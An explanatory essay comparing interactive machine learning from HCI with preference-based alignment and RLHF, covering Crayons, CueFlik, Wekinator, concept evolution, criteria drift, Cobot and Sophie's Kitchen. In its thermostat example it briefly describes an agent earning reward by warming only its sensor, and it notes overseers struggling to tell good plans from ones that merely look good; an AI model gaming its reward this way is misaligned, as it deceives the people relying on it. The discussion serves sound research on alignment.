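# Interactive machine learning and preference-based alignment: two histories of training machines from human judgements

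## Two research traditions that train machines from human judgements

Interactive machine learning and preference-based alignment are two approaches to training computer systems from human judgements. Interactive machine learning developed in the early 2000s within human-computer interaction (HCI), a field in which researchers study how people use computers and design systems based on their findings. Preference-based alignment developed from 2017 among machine-learning researchers concerned with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Its main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of training language models, including those behind ChatGPT. In both approaches, a person reacts to what a system has done, and the system changes in response.

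### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

A thermostat in a family home can illustrate most of the terms. An HCI researcher studying it would watch how the family uses the dial, ask what they think it does, and notice where they give up. In 1992 SIGCHI, the field's professional group, defined HCI to cover the design, evaluation and building of interactive systems, and the study of "the major phenomena surrounding them" (*What's HCI?*).

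Now suppose the thermostat has to learn the family's habits. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), a survey of interactive machine learning, describes how specialists usually do this. They gather data, choose which features of it matter, try several algorithms and tune the settings. The family might supply temperature records and answer a few questions. Some weeks later they get a new version that differs from the old one in many ways at once. One team that grouped proteins for biochemists worked this way. In each round, the specialists met the biochemists, who would object that two proteins did not belong together, and then went away to adjust the clustering. The team found this so slow that they wrote algorithms that let people explore and correct the groupings in a single sitting.

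In interactive machine learning, a person gives input, sees the updated model at once and responds to it. Amershi and colleagues describe the updates as rapid (they immediately follow the person's input), focused (they change only one aspect of the model) and incremental (each change is small). For example, a mother turns the heat down at nine in the evening, and the thermostat shows her the new schedule. She sees that it has also cut the heat at seven, when the children have their bath, and corrects it. She doesn't need to understand the algorithm, because each change is small enough for her to connect it with what she just did. She is an end user, the person who will use the trained system, rather than a hired labeller or a machine-learning specialist.

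An algorithm that must respond immediately often gives up some accuracy for speed. The mother's corrections also depend on what the thermostat showed her, and its next schedule depends on her corrections, so researchers cannot predict the result of their interaction by testing the algorithm alone. The survey counts a system as interactive machine learning only if people know they are teaching it, which excludes a thermostat that infers preferences from a motion sensor without people's knowledge.

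In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent learns from numerical rewards to choose actions that bring high total reward. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also uses a thermostat to explain this. The thermostat is the agent, and its two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. Over many rounds, the agent learns that heating a cold room brings more reward, and its policy shifts towards a sensible rule.

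How far ahead the agent looks depends on the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 written γ. The agent tries to maximise

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose that a step lasts ten minutes and a cold house takes six steps to warm. Each step of burning fuel costs a tenth of a point, and each comfortable step with the family at home earns one point. The family comes home at six. At five o'clock an agent with γ = 0.9 values the first comfortable step at 0.9⁶, about 0.53 of a point, with more to follow, and lights the boiler. An agent with γ = 0.1 values the same step at a millionth of a point, against an immediate cost of a tenth. It leaves the house cold, at five o'clock and at every later hour too. Researchers call an agent with a factor near 0 myopic.

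All this assumes that somebody has written down the right reward, but "within two degrees of 70" leaves out much of what a family wants, such as freedom from draughts, a quiet boiler at night and enough warmth for a grandmother who feels the cold. An agent rewarded for the reading on its sensor could also earn that reward by warming only the sensor. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connect this difficulty with the wider worry about misalignment, because a simple reward function often produces behaviour that scores well but fails to satisfy the people who wrote the function.

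The family could give the rewards themselves, but a reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, which is more time than anyone will spend supervising a boiler. A reward model reduces the work by learning to predict how a person would judge a behaviour or an answer. The family judges a few dozen evenings, the model learns to predict those judgements, and the agent then trains against the predictions on evenings that nobody has judged. RLHF usually refers to this arrangement.

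The setup differs somewhat for language models. According to Lambert, developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers, fit a reward model to those preferences, and use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole answer usually counts as a single action with a single reward, and developers set γ to 1, which means no discounting. It is as if the family asked for a warm evening and gave the whole evening's heating one mark.

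### From programming by demonstration to interactive machine learning

The HCI tradition grew out of programming by demonstration, in which a person performs a task on a computer and the computer writes a program to do the same. In *Watch What I Do* (1993), a collection on the subject, Kay thought the earliest such system was perhaps Teitelman's PILOT, while the editor, Allen Cypher, named David Smith's Pygmalion (1975) as the first in his introduction. Maulsby and Turransky's appendix to the book, *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*, goes back 23 years and includes work from neighbouring fields.

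Unlike a plain recording, these systems could generalise. A macro recorder stores mouse positions, so if an icon has moved since the recording, the replay drags the wrong file. A system that programs by demonstration tries to infer that the person meant "this month's advertisement", wherever its icon is. Kay saw that this was difficult because people have a very large range of intentions, and a system can recognise only the simplest of them unless something narrows the context.

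Two early HCI papers used the phrase "interactive machine learning" with rather different meanings. In *Interactive machine learning* (2001), published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, Ware and colleagues used it for people building a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) by hand in a visual display, often with no help from a learning algorithm. In *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), Fails and Olsen used it for a loop in which a person trains a classifier, looks at its output and corrects it. They illustrated the loop with Crayons, a painting tool for people who wanted camera-based interfaces and knew little about image processing. Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to HCI. Ware and colleagues had used it earlier, but Fails and Olsen's meaning is the one that lasted.

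The 2014 survey gathered a decade of such work from image search, music, recommender systems and robotics. Most of its examples from HCI concern classifiers and recommenders, while reinforcement learning appears mainly in work on robots and simulated agents. This imbalance remained in 2020, when Arzate Cruz and Igarashi wrote *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* for HCI researchers who, in their view, had not widely adopted reinforcement learning with a person in the loop and lacked the technical background to do so. Exchange between the two traditions has increased more recently. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) presents HCI work on interfaces designed specifically to collect the feedback that RLHF needs, including one that lets people compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs.

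### From preference-based reinforcement learning to language models

The ideas behind RLHF are much older than the method. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace "reward" to the study of animal behaviour and "reinforcement" to psychology, from which engineers took the word in the 1960s. The mathematics of adding up future reward came from control theory, and the belief that preferences can be measured goes back through economics to Jeremy Bentham. They consider the combination uneasy because a control problem usually has a best answer, such as the least energy that will do the job, while a model of human preferences cannot supply one.

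Around 2011, several researchers began to replace numerical rewards with comparisons. A family that can't give Tuesday's heating a numerical score may still be quite sure it was better than Wednesday's. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag introduced preference-based policy learning, and Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues introduced preference-based policy iteration. In *APRIL* (2012), which cites both papers, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag added active learning, where the learner chooses what to ask the person about. In a parallel line of work, people scored an agent's actions directly. Lambert names one such system, TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, as one of the first with an approach similar to modern RLHF.

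In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined preference learning with deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network represents the policy. They wrote that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's. They fitted a reward model to people's choices between short video clips, used it to train agents, and described their contribution as scaling the approach to far more complex tasks than earlier work had tried. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) then made reward modelling the basis of a research programme for alignment.

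Researchers first fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019. Over the next three years, others applied the method to summarising, answering questions with the help of a browser and, in OpenAI's InstructGPT, following instructions in general. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT. By late 2026, RLHF had become one component of what developers call post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. According to Lambert, RLHF is mainly used where no such check exists, for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

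### Human-robot interaction, on both sides

Human-robot interaction (HRI), the study of how people and robots work together, is a third community that belongs to both histories. It drew from the start on robotics, psychology and HCI. *Emergence of HRI as a Field*, by Goodrich and Schultz, dates its formation to the mid-1990s and early 2000s. The field's oldest regular meeting, RO-MAN, began in 1992 and was long mainly a roboticists' meeting. The ACM conference on HRI started in 2006, and in 2007 its sponsors included the ACM's groups for HCI and artificial intelligence and the IEEE's robotics society.

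Work on robots naturally raised questions about both rewards and people, since a robot needs a policy and its teacher is often standing next to it. Knox's work connected the two traditions. He and Stone published on learning from human reward at RO-MAN in 2012 and at Intelligent User Interfaces, an HCI conference, in 2013. Knox also co-wrote the 2014 survey of interactive machine learning, and Christiano and colleagues cite both TAMER and the 2013 paper. The two traditions were therefore in contact, which leaves the question of why only some findings passed between them.

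### What each tradition wanted

Cypher told readers that *Watch What I Do* was about interaction that would let end users ["gain more control of their personal computers"](Cypher's preface), not about machine learning or artificial intelligence.

Work on interactive machine learning aims to let people without training in the subject build learning systems for their own purposes. Amershi and colleagues share this aim and argue for giving those people more ways to take part than labelling examples. If a family wants a thermostat to keep the bathroom warm by Friday, for example, the researcher asks whether they can get it to do so in time and whether they will put up with the process.

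Christiano and colleagues begin with the need to "communicate complex goals" to reinforcement learners. They cite, among other works, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's article "Should we fear supersmart robots?" for the worry behind that need. Their method is meant to work for tasks that people cannot demonstrate but can recognise when done well. If the thermostat's successor ran a national power grid and understood it better than any engineer, the engineers could still approve or reject its plans, but they might no longer be able to tell a good plan from one that merely looks good. They would have to work out how to convey a goal to such a system, which the family never had to do.

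HCI researchers have mostly not asked this question. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment that reviews work from both fields, found that most studies of people collaborating with AI assumed an assistant less capable than its user. It also found that HCI researchers seldom study ratings and rankings, the main forms of feedback in RLHF, while machine-learning researchers do not fully use the more varied feedback that HCI has explored.

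The purposes of the two traditions do overlap. One of the four requirements that Christiano and colleagues set for their method is that non-experts should be able to teach with it, and Leike and colleagues define the alignment problem as getting agents to behave in accordance with "the user's intentions". Any HCI researcher could accept both aims. The traditions differ more clearly in how they treat a person's time. Another of the four requirements is economy with human feedback, so the less time people have to spend giving it, the better. In the 2014 survey, the aim is more often to increase people's involvement, provided that they get enough out of it.

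### Four verdicts on an earlier finding

Suppose HCI researchers find that people who come home to a cold house turn the dial far above the temperature they want, because they expect the room to warm faster. Some years later, engineers build a thermostat that learns from dial settings. If they cite the study and design the thermostat to give less weight to high settings made just after the front door opens, they carry the finding over. If they notice the habit in their own trials and report it without citing the study, they rediscover it. If they assume every setting is the temperature the person wants and never check, they neglect it. If their thermostat has no dial and learns instead from the family's weekly choice of which of two evenings was more comfortable, the finding is not transferable.

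| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Carried over | The later work cites the earlier one, and its text or design makes use of the finding |
| Rediscovered | The later work reports the same finding, and a check of its reference list shows no citation of the earlier work |
| Neglected | The later work relies on the contrary assumption and does not test it |
| Not transferable | The finding depended on a condition that one can name, and the later work has changed that condition |

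A citation alone does not show that researchers carried over an idea from earlier work. Christiano and colleagues write that their way of asking people for feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, which is enough to say that they carried it over. They also cite TAMER, but describe its algorithmic approach as less similar to theirs. This citation shows that they knew of TAMER, but not whether they used any particular finding from it.

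A keyword search is not enough to identify rediscovery, because different fields used different names for interactive machine learning or parts of it. Amershi and colleagues list "relevance feedback", "programming by demonstration" and "socially guided machine learning" among these names, and warn that the variety could lead to duplicate work. The check has to look for references to the earlier papers themselves. If the later work contains none, the researchers may never have heard of the finding or may have known of it and left it out, so a judgement of rediscovery describes only the published record.

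Researchers do not neglect a subject merely by not discussing it. Engineers who design a quieter boiler, for example, have not neglected the study of the dial, because their work does not depend on what a dial setting means.

The last verdict is the easiest to abuse, since anyone can dismiss an awkward result by saying that circumstances have changed. For example, advice on how heavily an agent should discount later rewards doesn't apply to the usual form of RLHF for language models, where the whole answer is one action and no later step follows. But that difference justifies setting aside only the advice about discounting. Findings about the people who give feedback, and what they mean by it, may hold just as well for a chatbot as for a robot.

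## Crayons and Wekinator: users who change their goals while training a classifier

People who give feedback to a learning system don't always start with a settled idea of what they want. Researchers in interactive machine learning encountered this early, because rapid rounds of feedback give people many chances to change their minds. This matters for RLHF because fitting a single reward model to a set of labels treats them all as if they reflected the same goal.

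### Crayons: paint, look, correct

Fails and Olsen's painting tool, Crayons, let designers build interfaces that respond to a hand or a laser pointer in front of a camera. Such an interface needs a classifier that picks out the pixels belonging to the hand or the laser spot. Once the classifier works, the remaining programming is much like programming for a mouse. But as Fails and Olsen explain in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* (2003), adjusting a hand-written classifier could take weeks or months.

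Suppose a designer who wants to track hands loads some photographs and defines two crayons, pink for skin and blue for background. She paints a few strokes of each on the first photograph, and every pixel under a stroke becomes a labelled example. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and shows its classification of the whole photograph as a translucent overlay. In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier labelled too much of the hand as background, so the designer painted more pink on the parts it had missed. The next classifier found most of the hand but also marked some of the background as skin. A few more strokes fixed most of that, and she could move on to the next photograph.

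Training had to take between one and three seconds, which ruled out most methods of the time. Those methods were designed for a small, carefully chosen set of features, few examples, and training that could run for days. In Crayons, each pixel had about 175 features, of which any one problem needed perhaps three to fifteen, and a designer could easily paint 100,000 pixels. Fails and Olsen rejected neural networks as far too slow to train and chose decision trees, which sort examples by testing one feature at a time. Instead of searching for the best possible cut-off on each feature, as an ordinary algorithm does, theirs looked only among the middle fifth of the values, which is quick and keeps the tree shallow.

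Fails and Olsen accepted a weaker learner because the designer could make up for its weaknesses. A hand tracker took about five minutes to build, so a classifier that trained in three seconds left time for dozens of corrections, each aimed at a mistake the designer could see. If training took an hour, the classifier would have to work with labels she chose before seeing where it failed. They wrote that their aim was to quickly reflect the designer's intent, as expressed in her examples, rather than to predict it in new situations. A tracker corrected only on daylight photographs may therefore fail at night. Their solution was to add new photographs whenever a failure turned up and, if necessary, to retrain afterwards on the same labels with a slower, better method.

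Fails and Olsen tested Crayons on five people and four problems. Each person trained a classifier until it matched the researchers' hand-labelled images on 98% of pixels. A skin classifier took 5 minutes 20 seconds on average to train, and a laser-spot classifier took 39 seconds. Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five people are too few for statistics, and their comparison with weeks of programming rests on their own experience rather than a control group. More usefully, they observed that people who painted a little and frequently checked the results finished sooner than those who painted a lot between rounds. Four of the five said they had mainly watched what the classifier was getting right and wrong.

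So people changed where they painted in response to what the classifier did. This test could not show whether they would also have changed their goal, because the researchers had fixed it in advance with their hand-labelled images.

### CueFlik: best matches, worst matches and undo

CueFlik, a tool for web image search, let people define categories such as "product photos" or "quiet scenery" by dragging in images that fit and images that didn't. It scored every other image by its distance from those examples:

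$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d_P}{d_P + d_N}$$

Here d_P is the distance to the nearest image the person accepted, and d_N is the distance to the nearest one they rejected. An image at distance 1 from an accepted example and 3 from a rejected one scores 0.75. CueFlik also learned which kind of distance to use. If someone accepted only yellow images and rejected only images of other colours, it gave more weight to hue and less to shape or texture.

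Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) used CueFlik to study what such a tool should display while someone trains it. Twelve people each used six versions of the interface. For each task, they received a sheet showing ten target images and tried to make a rule that would move similar images to the top of about 1,000 search results. CueFlik hid the ten targets, so participants could not check the score as they worked. Some versions displayed the whole ranking, while others displayed only the 50 best and 50 worst matches.

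When people saw only the extremes of the ranking, they made better rules from fewer examples in less time. The difference in quality just reached statistical significance (p ≈ 0.044), and the study had only twelve participants, so the result calls for some caution. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that the full ranking drew people's attention to the borderline images in its middle. People found small inconsistencies there and kept adding examples to fix them, which may have taught CueFlik irrelevant details. The researchers also tried adding the images CueFlik was most uncertain about to the display, since active learning recommends asking about those. This made no significant difference to the quality of the rules.

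*Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) reports that people using CueFlik often kept training after their model had reached its best point, and ended with a worse one. They noticed the decline but could not return to an earlier model. The researchers therefore added an undo function, a way to remove examples, and a history from which people could restore earlier models. People used these features in 68% of the tasks where they had them, and produced better final models in the same amount of time.

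The history also included a graph of each model's estimated accuracy, which did not help. People with the history display spent longer and did more, but their models were no better. One of them said, "I wanted the graph to go up". CueFlik calculated the estimate by leaving out each labelled example in turn and checking whether the others predicted it, so the graph measured how well a person's examples agreed with one another. People could raise the estimate by adding easy examples that did not improve the search.

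In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2010), Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues concluded more broadly from the same work that people should compare several possible models and, as the 2011 paper puts it, ask how different labels would affect the system in relation to their goals. Earlier research had assumed that the person's job was to answer the question "what class is this object?"

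This changes what a label means. Suppose a man training the "quiet scenery" rule has seen enough beaches, so he rejects a quiet one to push the ranking towards forests. This is a sensible way to steer CueFlik, and he can undo it if it goes too far. But if someone later fits a reward function to his labels, the rejection will wrongly count as evidence that the beach isn't quiet scenery.

### Wekinator: students and a cellist

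The participants in the measured CueFlik tasks also worked towards targets somebody else had chosen, whereas Wekinator's users chose their own. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman built Wekinator for people who wanted to make musical instruments controlled by gestures, such as moving an arm in front of a webcam. The musician records pairs of gestures and sounds, a neural network learns to fill in the sounds for positions in between, and the musician tests the instrument by playing it.

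In their 2014 survey, Amershi and colleagues report that students who used Wekinator in a course combining music and computer science learned to recognise noise in their own training examples and to give cleaner ones. Some also changed their goals to match what they had seen the learning algorithm do.

In a follow-up, a professional cellist tried to train Wekinator to recognise her gestures and found that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. A student who gives up on a sound because the network can't produce it has learned about the network, but the cellist learned something about her own playing that was true whether or not she used the software again.

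These observations show that people change their goals as they work, but the survey doesn't report how many students did so or how much their goals changed. Better evidence of how often this happens comes from people sorting web pages into categories.

### Concept evolution

Kulesza and colleagues named this phenomenon "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). The term refers to change in a labeller's idea of a category, such as "spam" or "travel-related web pages". Someone labelling travel pages may begin with hotels and flights, then come across a page about vaccinations for tourists and a news report about an airline's bankruptcy. They have to decide whether each counts as travel, because the word alone doesn't settle it. By the hundredth page, they may have a much sharper idea of the category, and their first twenty labels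 may no longer fit it.

In a keynote talk, Amershi (2016) presented a test of how common this is. Nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so the labels on about 37 of the 200 changed.

Carelessness could explain some of that. But if a person only slips occasionally, about as many pages should move from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". If their idea of the category has become broader or narrower, most of the changes should go one way. By a statistical test of symmetry, the labels of six of the nine experts had changed significantly, even though these specialists knew what inconsistent labels do to a model. The test can't distinguish a better-considered category from a stricter mood on the second day, and it wouldn't detect a change in someone who had added as many pages as they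 removed.

Kulesza and colleagues propose structured labelling as a remedy. The labeller still sorts items into the main categories, but also groups and tags them within each one. Vaccination pages, for example, go into their own tagged group under "travel". If the labeller later decides that health advice doesn't count as travel, they can move the whole group at once, without having to remember which of 200 pages the change affects. In five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, Kulesza and colleagues examined how concepts evolve in practice and found that structured labelling made people's labels more consistent than ordinary labelling did.

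Consistent labels can still be inaccurate, since a person can apply a bad definition consistently. But when the labeller is also the end user, the only standard of accuracy may be what that person decides on reflection. In that case, it helps a great deal if the labels at least agree with that decision.

Later researchers took up the idea. *Machine Teaching* (Simard and colleagues, 2017) cites concept evolution as one of the problems that traditional machine learning doesn't address. It proposes a discipline, also called machine teaching, that would try to improve the teacher's work while taking the learning algorithm as given. The discipline would measure performance against human effort, including how productive the teacher is and how well the work scales when several people contribute. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes how closely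 the proposal follows programming, with version control and the division of a problem into parts. Programmers expect requirements to change and keep old versions for that reason, while people who label examples yes or no in a spreadsheet usually do neither.

*The Exploratory Labeling Assistant* (2018) also cites the 2014 paper and applies its finding in a tool for analysts who start with a rough idea of their categories and develop it as they read.

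Hired labellers with written guidelines may not avoid the problem, even though somebody else has defined the category beforehand. According to *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), complete guidelines are often prohibitively hard to write, even for seemingly simple concepts, and different workers fill the gaps differently. Screening out bad workers doesn't help, because honest workers produce these inconsistencies too. Revolt instead treats disagreement between workers as a sign that the category is ambiguous. Whoever wrote the guidelines then has to settle the questions that a lone labeller would have met while labelling. *DynamicLabels* (Park, Ko and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for that stage, which lets practitioners revise a set of labels after seeing how a crowd responds to it, including edge cases they might have overlooked.

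### Criteria drift

By 2024 many developers were using one language model to grade another's output. They might ask a model to check that a summary is polite, or have it write a short program that checks the length. These automatic graders have the faults of the models that produce them, so somebody has to check the graders. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps with this. It is mixed-initiative, meaning either the person or the machine may take the next step. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate graders for each. Meanwhile, it asks the person to grade a sample of outputs by hand, then selects the candidates that agree best with those grades.

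This procedure seems to require that people know their criteria before they start grading. Shankar and colleagues found that people often didn't, and that grading outputs helped them work out the criteria they needed for grading. They called this criteria drift.

The definition of criteria drift is close to that of concept evolution ten years earlier, but similarity alone doesn't make it a rediscovery. Criteria drift is also a poor example of alignment researchers rediscovering what HCI researchers already knew, because EvalGen is itself HCI research and even uses the field's vocabulary of mixed initiative.

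The two cases also differ in that the web pages in the 2014 work would have been the same whatever the labeller thought of them, while a language model's outputs change when developers train it. Shankar and colleagues found that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. They consider this a serious problem for any method that assumes people can decide how to evaluate a model independently of its outputs. For example, a developer might not think to write "do not invent a discount code" until a model has invented one. If developers then train the model to stop, its next version will make other mistakes, and those will suggest other criteria.

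EvalGen also makes a version of the Crayons loop of judging, looking and correcting possible with large language models, even though nobody can retrain such a model in three seconds between brush strokes. The user's grades only select among graders that the tool has already written, which is a far smaller job than retraining the model.

### One reward function, two criteria

An invented example shows what happens when a change of criterion goes unnoticed. A woman at an online shop grades automatic replies to customers waiting for refunds. She marks each reply 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. A reply may or may not apologise, and it may or may not give the refund date. All four combinations are equally common.

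For the first 120 replies, she accepts any that apologises. Then she reads a long, gracious apology that never mentions when the customer will get the money, and realises she has been asking for the wrong thing. For the next 80, she accepts only replies that give a date. A developer then fits one reward function to all 200 marks, which here means giving each kind of reply its average mark.

| Kind of reply | Accepted before the change | Accepted after the change | Fitted reward |
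|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and date | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| Apology only | 30 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 0.6 |
| Date only | 0 of 30 | 20 of 20 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 0.0 |

When the system has room for both an apology and a date, it includes both, and nobody notices anything wrong. But if a text message has space for only one, the system will always send the apology, which makes every such message unacceptable under her current criterion.

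The usual check would not reveal the problem. If the developer counts a reward above 0.5 as a prediction of "acceptable", the function matches 160 of the 200 marks, or 80%. That is close to the rate at which Amershi's nine experts agreed with themselves, so the developer could easily attribute the mismatches to noise. But the function represents the woman's change of mind as a mild and rather erratic preference for apologies, and on new replies in the same mix it would match her judgements only half the time.

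If she goes on grading while the system trains, the error corrects itself fairly soon. The system sends apologies without dates, she rejects them, and after 26 rejections their average mark falls below 0.4, so a date without an apology becomes the better choice. If she stopped grading before training began, the error never corrects itself. Discarding all the marks from before the change would also fix it, but half of them were still right. With structured labelling, she could have kept "apology, no date" and "date, no apology" as separate groups, and moving those two groups would bring all 200 marks into line with what she now wants.

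That repair assumes her second criterion is the better one. She may have overreacted to one infuriating letter, and in another month she may want the apologies back. The order of the labels shows that she changed her mind, but she has to explain why.

### Whether users settle for less

Someone could object that much of this adaptation isn't a benefit. A student who changes goals because the software can't make the instrument they wanted has given something up. Amershi and colleagues write that Wekinator's users changed their behaviour in ways that let them create instruments "to their satisfaction". But users can become more satisfied because the instrument improved or because they came to expect less.

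The objection does little to weaken the measured results for Crayons and CueFlik. The researchers set the target in those tests, as hand-labelled pixels or ten images on a sheet of paper, so nobody could do better by lowering their aims. For the same reason, the tests don't show what happens when people are free to change their goals. Wekinator's users had that freedom, but the survey reports no outside standard for judging their results. The evidence that interactive training gets people a better model therefore comes from different studies than the evidence that it changes their goals, and support for one claim doesn't count as support for the other.

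How much a lowered goal matters depends on who bears the loss. In music the loss is often small, because composers have always written for what an instrument can do, and a student on a course may have had only a vague sound in mind. It can matter more for a hand tracker, whose training photographs, Fails and Olsen note, need to include a variety of skin colours. A designer might find that the tracker works poorly on dark skin and decide that a tracker for light-skinned users is good enough. That designer has also adapted a goal to the capabilities of the learner, but the people with dark skin had no part in the decision.

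People can also end up with a tool that does less than they wanted without lowering their goal or knowing that it falls short. In the last part of the 2008 study, Fogarty and colleagues let participants invent their own categories, such as "sports action shots" and "religious iconography". CueFlik had no representation of sport, but it could find action shots among pictures of basketball because they tended to share a visual feature, such as a large patch of one colour from a player's shirt. Participants could easily believe that it had learned their category. When some of them tried to refine a rule with images that were related in meaning but looked different, the ranking changed in ways they couldn't predict.

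Natarajan and colleagues accept that people adapt their goals to what a system learns, and argue that where a person remains in control, evaluation should rely less on fixed benchmarks and more on measures specific to the users. That seems right for cases like the cellist's, where training taught the person something. But a measure based only on what users want at the end will rate a system that wore them down as highly as one that helped them. It would help to record what people wanted at the start and why they changed it, and later to offer them a more capable system. If a student then went back to the sound they had abandoned, that would show they had only been settling for what the earlier software could do.

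## Sophie's Kitchen: people use reward to give instructions

A learning system can misinterpret feedback even from someone whose goal never changes. A reinforcement learner treats rewards as judgements of what it has just done, but the people giving them often mean something else.

### Cobot and its 254 trainers

LambdaMOO, which Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990, was an online world made entirely of text. Its users talked in shared rooms and typed verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. In May 2000 its makers began letting it speak unprompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as starting a topic, introducing two people to each other or staying silent (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *Cobot*, 2001).

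Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot credited the signal to its last unprompted action, and the learning algorithm assigned some of it to earlier ones. Hugs counted as weak rewards and spanks as weak punishments. But many users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from either, according to *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2000), a longer account by the same team, so some of this "training" was probably just people being sociable. Cobot also answered questions, and a user who rewarded a good answer was unknowingly rewarding whatever Cobot had last said unprompted.

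Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments, about one for every twenty actions. Of the 254 users who gave any, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and one, User M, gave 594. The researchers had expected a few enthusiasts, so Cobot learned from each user separately and combined the results according to who was in the room. For most users it found no clear preference. For User M it learned to start roll calls, a word game popular in LambdaMOO, 99% of the time, compared with 22% by chance.

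Yet Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. People in LambdaMOO valued novelty, so an action they enjoyed in May could irritate them by August. Users also stopped giving feedback once Cobot behaved as they wished. The evidence for this second explanation comes mainly from only two dedicated trainers, User M and one other, who gave feedback less often as Cobot learned what they liked. Bored trainers would also give less feedback. Either way, a learner can't safely assume that users who give no feedback are indifferent to what it does.

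### Baking a cake with Sophie

Cobot's makers could only guess what a hug meant, but Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal set up an experiment in which some rewards could hardly be judgements of past behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), 18 people played Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which they taught a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Sophie had flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and could move between a shelf, a table and an oven. She had to mix the ingredients in the bowl, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven.

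Sophie used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow from taking action a in situation s, and corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If an action turns out better than Sophie estimated, the term in brackets is positive and she becomes more likely to repeat that action. The algorithm always credits r to the action she has just taken.

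Players dragged the mouse up to give a positive reward and down to give a negative one. If they began the drag on an object, the reward was about that object. Thomaz and Breazeal told players that they could not tell Sophie what to do and that rewards were for feedback only.

Even so, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray. Sophie hadn't done anything useful with it yet, so the reward makes sense as advice to use it next, not as praise. But Q-learning has no way to represent advice. Suppose Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf by mistake, and the player rewards the empty bowl to get her to pick it up. The algorithm credits the reward to putting back the eggs, which makes Sophie more likely to repeat the mistake.

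Players also gave more positive rewards than negative ones. Generosity could explain that, but it is harder to explain the rewards for empty bowls that way, because a generous player could have waited for Sophie to do something right.

### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal then added a way for players to give the instructions they had been trying to give through rewards. A player could click on an object, and Sophie would choose her next action from those involving it. Rewards worked as before. If a player clicked on the bowl, Sophie might pick it up, and the player could then reward her for that.

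| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 17 | 11 |
| Mean number of trials to learn the task | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Mean number of actions | 816 | 368 |

Players with guidance needed about half as many trials and less than half as many actions. Dividing mean actions by mean trials gives roughly 29 actions per trial without guidance and 25 with it, so most of the reduction in actions came from needing fewer trials.

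The groups were small, and Thomaz and Breazeal recruited the guidance players later instead of assigning people to the two versions at random, so the later players may have differed in patience or experience with games. Still, those differences would have to be quite big to explain a result this large. We would also expect guidance to help, because a learner that starts by trying things at random will succeed sooner if someone who knows the recipe narrows its choices.

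For the same reason, the speed-up doesn't itself show that the first players had been trying to guide Sophie. Guidance would have helped even if nobody had ever rewarded an empty bowl. The evidence about what people mean by reward comes from the first study. The second shows how much a learner can gain when its designers account for that meaning.

### Reinforcement or communication

In a later psychology study, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested a more general version of the question by comparing two accounts of what teachers expect. If teachers use feedback as reinforcement, they expect the learner to want the reward and act to get more of it. If they use it as communication, they expect the learner to work out from the reward which behaviour they want. For example, a child who gets a sticker for using the toilet may think "this is how I get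 stickers" or "this must be the right place to go".

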